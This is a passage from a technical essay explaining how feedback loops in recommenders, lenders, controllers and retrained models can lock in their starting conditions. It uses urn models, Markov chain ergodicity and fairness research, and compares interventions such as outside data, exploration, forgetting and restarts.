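Changing the early data tests the causal claim more directly. An operator could replace an agent's first ten memories, run the original and altered versions many times, and compare them at several later dates. If the gap between them shrinks as a power of the amount of data, the rate at which it shrinks gives the steepness of the drift near the limit. If the gap stays constant, the early data have a lasting effect. With a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect requires about 63 runs of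 each version, while a 10-point effect requires 16.

Some live systems allow a simpler experiment that treats each item as having its own small history. A website could give a small boost to 500 of its next 1,000 new items, chosen at random, and compare the two halves a year later. The comparison may overstate the boost's effect, because boosted items take clicks from the others.

Testing a loop that runs through people requires separate groups of people, as in Music Lab's parallel worlds. To test the lock-in hypothesis, a company could randomly assign users to eight groups and repeatedly retrain a separate model on each group's conversations. Another eight groups would use models that never learned from users. If beliefs diverged more among the groups with retrained models than among the others, the loop would be the likely cause. People in different groups would still talk to one another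 and read the same news, which would make the groups more alike and could hide part of the effect.

An operator can avoid long runs by estimating the drift function, showing people different popularity figures and recording what they choose. In the earlier example of customers who ask three others, an even split is stable if they follow the majority with probability 0.8 and unstable at 0.9. When an option's share is 60%, the next customer chooses it 58.9% of the time at 0.8 and 61.8% of the time at 0.9. About 2,400 choices at that share would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases.

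Records from a single history are less useful for this purpose because they cover only the shares the system has passed through and mix the effect of popularity with changes in quality. As an option's share grows, it may attract more people because it is popular or because it has improved.

None of these tests separates merit from a shared bias, since both produce the same winner every time. Telling them apart requires a measure of quality that the loop cannot affect. Music Lab used listeners who saw nobody else's choices, and the Oakland policing study used a health survey of drug use. For keyboards, the fairest comparison would randomly assign beginners to QWERTY or Dvorak and give both groups the same training. Dvorak's studies of beginners instead compared students of different ages at different schools.

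## Changes that make a loop forget its starting point

An operator who finds that a system has locked in can push it into a better state or change how it learns. A push may wear off, but a change to the learning rule removes the influence of the starting point altogether if the changed system approaches the same long-run behaviour from every start.

### One long-run distribution

The standard test of whether a loop forgets its starting point treats the system as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present state. Suppose a chatbot writes in either a formal or a casual style and tends to repeat the style of its last conversation. It switches to casual after 10% of formal conversations and to formal after 20% of casual ones. If two thirds of a large number of copies are formal, one copy in 15 switches in each direction, so the mix stays the same. Such a mix is an invariant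 distribution. This chatbot has only one, and its copies approach it from any start, because each conversation removes 30% of the remaining difference in the share of formal copies between those that began formal and those that began casual.

A loop forgets its starting point only if it has a single invariant distribution and converges to it from every start. If the chatbot never switched styles, every mix of styles would be invariant and each copy would keep its original style. If it switched after every conversation, half and half would be the only invariant distribution, but two copies that started in different styles would always stay out of step. The starting style would affect which style a copy used at a given time, but not how often it used each style in the long run.

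The state must include everything that affects the system's future, such as its stored notes and the totals behind its rankings. If an urn keeps gaining balls, it has no invariant distribution, so the test applies only to the share of each color. To pass, these shares must approach the same limit in every run.

### Shared states and shrinking differences

A system passes the test if it has some chance of reaching the same states from any current state. Whatever the chatbot's last style, its next conversation is formal with probability at least 20% and casual with probability at least 10%. For two copies in different styles, the probabilities for the next style therefore overlap by at least 30%. The usual proof uses the same random choice for both copies in that overlap. Once the copies reach the same state, they can share every later choice and stay together, so the chance that they still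 differ after n conversations is at most 0.7^n.

*On quantitative hypocoercivity estimates based on Harris-type theorems* (2022) traces this idea to the mathematician Doeblin. A proof in *Bellman Conformal Inference* (2024) gives the general bound. If every L steps the states have at least a fraction δ of their probability in common, the remaining influence of the start after n steps is at most

(1 − δ)^(n/L),

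with n/L rounded down. Random restarts meet this condition directly. A system that returns to a fixed initial state with probability 1% per round loses all but 1% of the start's influence within 459 rounds.

In a system with unlimited states, such as a forecast that can take any value, the next-step probability distributions from all states seldom share a common part. *Yet another look at Harris' ergodic theorem for Markov chains* (2008) gives a short proof of Harris' theorem, which requires a common part only for states in a central region, as long as the process keeps drifting back there.

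Another condition for forgetting is that updates bring two copies of the loop closer together over time. It applies to iterated function systems, which pick one of several update rules at random in each step. Suppose one rule halves the distance between any two states, another multiplies it by 1.5, and each has probability one half. Two steps that use each rule once shrink the distance to 75% of its original value, so differences eventually vanish even though half the steps enlarge them. Formally, the average logarithm of the ratio of new distance to old must be below zero. The theorem also requires each rule's probability to stay above some positive minimum in every state and to change smoothly from state to state.

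The loop needs the minimum probability to forget its starting point. In the neutral learner with constant 1% steps, both possible updates shrink any difference between two starting points by 1%, yet the learner still locks in at all red or all black because a colour that has nearly vanished is hardly ever drawn. If a fair coin decides 1% of the draws, each colour always has a probability of at least 0.5%, and the learner has the same long-run distribution from any starting point.

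A learner can forget its start much more slowly than shrinking by 1% per step suggests. With constant steps, the majority rule in which customers follow the majority 90% of the time also meets every condition, but when each step is 1%, crossing from one region to the other takes around a million steps. Two copies on opposite sides of one half usually draw different colours, so they seldom apply the same update.

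A loop can forget its starting point even if its predictions never settle. Hardt also analyses retraining while the strength of feedback and the underlying quality of items keep changing. If feedback, after any penalty, carries over at most 80% of a prediction in each round, the difference between two models with different starting points shrinks by about 99% within 20 rounds. Their predictions then stay nearly identical as they continue to change with the environment.

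### Controllers that add up past errors

Control engineers including Jakub Mareček and Robert Shorten have applied these conditions to systems that steer many people or machines at once. *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles* (Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues, 2018) considers an authority that broadcasts a signal, such as a price. Users respond with some randomness, and the authority compares their total use with a target before it sets the next signal. The researchers call the system predictable if each user's average use over time converges to a value that does not depend on the starting conditions.

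Many controllers have integral action, which means they add up past errors and base the signal on the sum. The sum keeps changing until the errors average zero, so the controller reaches its target. Fioravanti and colleagues proved that such a controller can reach its target and still make individual users' outcomes depend on the starting point.

The theorem covers users who choose among a limited number of actions, such as on and off. Suppose the target is to have five of ten users on, and the controller adds a tenth of each error to its sum. The errors are whole numbers, so the sum changes by multiples of 0.1. A sum that starts at 0 can therefore never reach the same value as one that starts at 0.05, which rules out a single attracting distribution.

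In the researchers' example, five users tend to be on when the signal is above 5, and the other five when it is below 1. The researchers started the controller's internal state at either 50 or −50 and ran 2,000 simulations. Under the response curves they chose, a user in the first group is on 97% of the time after a start at 50 and 2% of the time after a start at −50. On average, five users are on in both cases, so an operator who watched only the total would see nothing wrong.

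That gap is far larger than the theorem implies, and it may not be permanent. When the signal is far above 5 or far below 1, the average error is exactly zero, so the signal moves at random instead of being steered back. Fioravanti and colleagues compared the outcomes after 1,000 rounds, but from the low start the signal would probably need tens of thousands of rounds to reach levels at which the first group switches on.

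Letting the stored sum decay by 1% per round removed the dependence on the start but left a small permanent error, which should be roughly a tenth of a user with these settings. *Predictability and Fairness in Load Aggregation with Deadband* (Difonzo, Roubalík and Marecek, 2023) reports that a deadband, which makes a controller ignore small errors, does not help.

Integral action does not always cause this problem. If each user's consumption rises smoothly with the signal, a sum that is too high causes too much use, and the resulting errors bring the sum back down. The danger is greatest when many allocations produce the same total. For example, suppose a lender set separate cut-offs for two groups but adjusted both using only its overall default rate. Many pairs of cut-offs could meet its target, and the lender might stay near whichever pair it started with.

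### Equal impact

Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) base a definition of fairness on predictability in *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*. Equal treatment means that every user gets the same information in a single round. Equal impact applies to repeated decisions and requires each user's average outcome to converge to a value that does not depend on the starting point and is the same for all users, or for all users in a class, such as those with similar incomes.

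Equal treatment can lead to unequal outcomes. A lender that offers $50,000 to everyone who has never defaulted treats applicants equally. But if one group has lower incomes, more of its members will default, and the lender will refuse them from then on. Lending each applicant three times their salary treats people differently, but may let more of them repay and build a good record.

For yes-or-no decisions, Zhou and colleagues guarantee that averages do not depend on the starting point if users can get from any state to any other and do not move in a fixed cycle. A lender that never reconsiders a refused applicant loses this guarantee, because the applicant cannot repair the record that led to the refusal.

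Zhou and colleagues tested the idea in five simulations of 1,000 American households each, covering 2002 to 2020. The lender retrained its scorecard every year on income and repayment history. Average default rates fell to similar levels for Black, white and Asian households. This is weak evidence that the effects of a bad start would fade with such a lender, because the simulation drew each household's income afresh every year, whereas real poverty often persists. Similar default rates also do not imply similar access to loans. On the example scorecard, a household with an income of $15,000 or less scores at most 0, below the cut-off of 0.4, so it gets no loan however good its repayment record.

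Proving these properties for a real system is difficult. *humancompatible.interconnect* (Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit that tests for them. A developer describes the AI system, its users and how their responses feed back into it. The toolkit then simulates the loop, estimates how much an average step shrinks the difference between two states, and plots the system's output from several starting values.

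An estimated factor below 1 suggests that the loop forgets its start but does not prove it, because the factor must be below 1 for every pair of states and a simulation covers only some of them. A factor above 1 does not prove lock-in either, since the toolkit averages the ratios rather than their logarithms. For example, two equally likely rules that multiply differences by 0.5 and 1.6 have an average ratio of 1.05, yet two typical steps, one with each rule, shrink a difference to 80% of its original size. Nazarov and colleagues say the main limitation is scale. Methods with a known margin of error work for neural networks with depths and widths in the hundreds, while methods that handle networks of any size do not guarantee a margin of error.

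The group has also applied the theory outside lending. Griggs, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Predictability and Fairness in the Interconnections of Ensembles*, extend it to two-sided markets such as ride-hailing. Ghosh, Mareček and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability and Fairness in Social Sensing*, use it to divide work among parked cars that search for a missing person. They point out that ergodicity lets developers trust a simulation regardless of where it started.

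### One urn under several rules

An urn that starts with 50 red and 50 black balls shows how forgetting and outside data interact. Under Pólya's rule, the share of red settles at a random value, usually within about 10 percentage points of 50%.

If each step instead removes a random ball and replaces it with a copy of a ball drawn from the same 100, the total stays fixed. One colour eventually disappears, after about 6,900 steps on average, and the urn never changes again. The same process occurs when each model learns only from its predecessor's samples. Removing balls means the urn ends up all red or all black, whereas before, the share of each colour settled near one half.

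Which balls leave the urn also matters. In *A Finite Memory Interacting Pólya Contagion Network and its Approximating Dynamical Systems* (2020), added balls leave after a fixed number of draws but the starting balls stay permanently, so neither colour can vanish and the starting mix keeps its influence. If a single urn of this kind starts with one red and nine black balls, red averages 10% however long the process runs. A developer who always keeps the original dataset and discards only newer data gives that dataset the same permanent role.

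A small inflow from outside removes the lock-in. If a fair coin sometimes decides the colour of the new ball, instead of a draw from the urn, a colour that has vanished can return. Physicists call this process the noisy voter model, in which people mostly copy one another but sometimes choose independently. *Herding and idiosyncratic choices* (2018) gives the amount of independent choice at which the model's behaviour changes. For an urn of N balls, the change comes when the coin decides a fraction 2/(N + 2) of the new ones, or one in 51 when N is 100. Below that fraction, the urn spends most of its time with nearly all its balls the same colour. Above it, the urn spends most of its time near an even mix.

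| New balls decided by the coin | Long-run behaviour | Time with at least 90 balls of one colour | Steps needed to halve the effect of the starting mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stuck on one colour | 100% | Never halves |
| 1 in 500 | Switches between nearly all red and nearly all black | 82% | 35,000 |
| 1 in 51 | Every mix is equally likely | 22% | 3,500 |
| 1 in 10 | Usually near half and half | Under 1% | 690 |

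All three urns with an inflow are ergodic, but an observer could easily mistake the one with the smallest inflow for a locked-in system. *Mean First Passage Time of the Symmetric Noisy Voter Model* (Kazakevičius and Kononovicius, 2025) gives formulas for how long such a process takes to get from one share to another. By its equation, an urn takes about 90,000 steps on average to go from 10% red to 90% when one ball in 500 comes from outside, and about 22,000 when one in 51 does.

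Averages can also mislead. If the outside source is 70% red and supplies one ball in 500, the urn averages 70% red over a long run. But it is almost entirely red most of the time and almost entirely black for much of the rest, so at a random moment it is rarely close to 70% red.

An urn that keeps all its balls can also reach a single limit, provided independent balls keep arriving. *Urn models with two types of strategies* (2017) proves a law of large numbers for an urn that receives both copied and independent balls. A large stock of outside data at the start does not have the same effect. *Weak ergodicity breaking induced by global memory effects* (2016) describes a rule that combines a starting stock with a growing record of past draws, and history matters however large that stock is. With 1,000 balls at the start, half of them red, the final share of red balls still has a standard deviation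 of 1.6 percentage points across runs.

### Comparing the changes

The next table compares these changes with others for policing software, recommenders and retrained models. Each can fail even when an operator applies it correctly.

| Change | What it needs | Speed | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside data | An inflow that never dries up | Fast if the system drops old data, often very slow if it keeps everything | Collecting and checking the data | The source is biased, or earlier outputs have influenced it |
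| Exploration | Endless trials of every option | Depends on how often trials occur | Worse choices in the meantime, sometimes at people's expense | Trials become too rare, or the system ranks by totals that swamp them |
| Reweighting by exposure | Known exposure, above zero, for every option | Fast when exposure is fairly even | Noisier estimates | Exposure changes what people want, or an option gets none |
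| Weaker feedback | Updates that shrink differences on average | Fast when the model retrains fully each round | Shifts the limit | The loop settles on a single wrong answer |
| Forgetting | A continuing source of variety | Speeds up the response to new data | Loses rare cases and adds noise | A neutral loop ends on one option |
| Random restarts | A restart state that does not depend on history | Influence of the start falls by a fixed fraction per round | Loses useful learning too | The restart state contains the original bias |
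| Parallel runs | Copies that share no data, and an independent test of quality | Each copy stays as locked in as before | Several times the data or computing power | All copies share the same bias |

The right combination of changes depends on what is wrong with the loop. Outside data and exploration provide evidence about options that the system would otherwise drop. Reweighting and weaker feedback change the drift and may leave the loop with one stable point instead of several. Forgetting old data lets a system change faster but gives it no new evidence. A recommender that starts to discard old clicks should therefore also show some items at random and correct its click data for the position of each item.

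Weaker feedback also affects where a system settles. Developers often add a prior, a built-in assumption that counts as a little extra data. In ordinary learning, real data soon outweigh it, but in *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo (2025) finds that priors and regularisation matter when a model trains mainly on its own output. A prior can make every run end in the same place, but that place then reflects the developer's assumption.

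Parallel runs, unlike the other changes, leave the loop as it is. In the earlier example of a site that ranks two links by clicks, the worse link ended up permanently on top in 19% of runs. If an operator ran three separate copies, the worse link would end up on top in all three only 0.7% of the time. To benefit, the operator would need a way to tell which ranking was better, such as a panel of readers who had not seen any of the rankings. Following the majority of the three copies would still put the worse link on top about 9% of the time.

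### One-time pushes

A push changes a system's state but not its rule, so whether the push lasts depends on the drift. Pólya's urn has no drift, so the effect of a push is permanent. Adding 20 black balls to an urn with 60 red and 40 black lowers the expected final share of red from 60% to 50%. In a loop with a single stable point, the effect fades. The false head starts of 110 votes to 10 in van de Rijt's experiment wore off this way.

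If a loop has several stable points, a push has a lasting effect only when it moves the system into the region around another one. For example, the urn in which customers follow the majority 90% of the time has stable points at 15% and 85% red and an unstable one at 50%. Suppose it holds 10,000 balls, 8,500 of them red. If an operator adds 6,000 black balls, the red share falls to 53% and almost certainly climbs back towards 85%. If the operator adds 7,500 instead, the share falls to 49% and then heads for 15%.

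A push that barely crosses the boundary takes effect very slowly, because the drift is weak near an unstable point. If red is at 49%, its distance from one half doubles only when the urn grows 32-fold. Adding 15,000 black balls would take red straight to 34%, much closer to its new stable point. Acting early takes far fewer balls. When the urn held 100 balls, 85 of them red, adding more than 70 black balls would have brought red below one half.

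Instead of applying a large push, an operator can temporarily increase the step size. In the constant-step version of this loop, a learner that moves 1% of the way towards each observation takes around a million updates to change regions. By the same approximation, doubling the step size cuts this to about 30,000. The system may settle in the same region again, so the operator has to check where it is going before returning to small steps.

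### Ergodic but still unsatisfactory

A loop that forgets its starting point can lose something valuable. In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) studied image generators that repeatedly learned from or responded to their own pictures. They modelled several of these loops as ergodic, meaning that their long-run behaviour does not depend on where they start. When they retrained a generator on handwritten digits, the digits stayed recognisable but became repetitive. With more varied photographs, most objects disappeared within five rounds, leaving textures and blobs of colour.

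Vats and colleagues classed one loop as non-ergodic. It passed images back and forth between a model that turns horses into zebras and one that does the reverse, and different images settled into separate regions. They judged whether a loop had reached its long-run behaviour by checking whether the statistics of its images had stopped changing. A loop with several possible endings would also pass that check once it had reached one of them, so the evidence for ergodicity is weaker than the evidence for decline.

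Ergodic systems can be biased for simpler reasons too. The patrol urn that counts residents' reports and police discoveries equally ends up sending 60% of patrols to the busier area wherever it starts, but the correct share is 57%. Restarting it or running more copies would reproduce the error. Correcting the long-run share requires changing the rule, for example by discarding some of what patrols find.

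Ergodicity makes each user's average predictable, but the averages can still differ widely. In the example with ten users, the controller whose stored sum decays ends up with the signal near 5 whatever its initial state. By the published response curves, the first five users are then on about 95% of the time and the other five about 3%. Equal impact would require users to respond alike, or a controller that took account of how much each had already received.

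Finally, a loop can forget too slowly for anyone to benefit. Suppose a company retrains a model every week, discards the old data, and takes 1% of each training set from outside the loop. An error in the original data then takes 69 weeks to halve. If the company replaces the whole system every year, more than half the error remains when the system is retired, and the error can pass to the new model if it trains on the old model's output.
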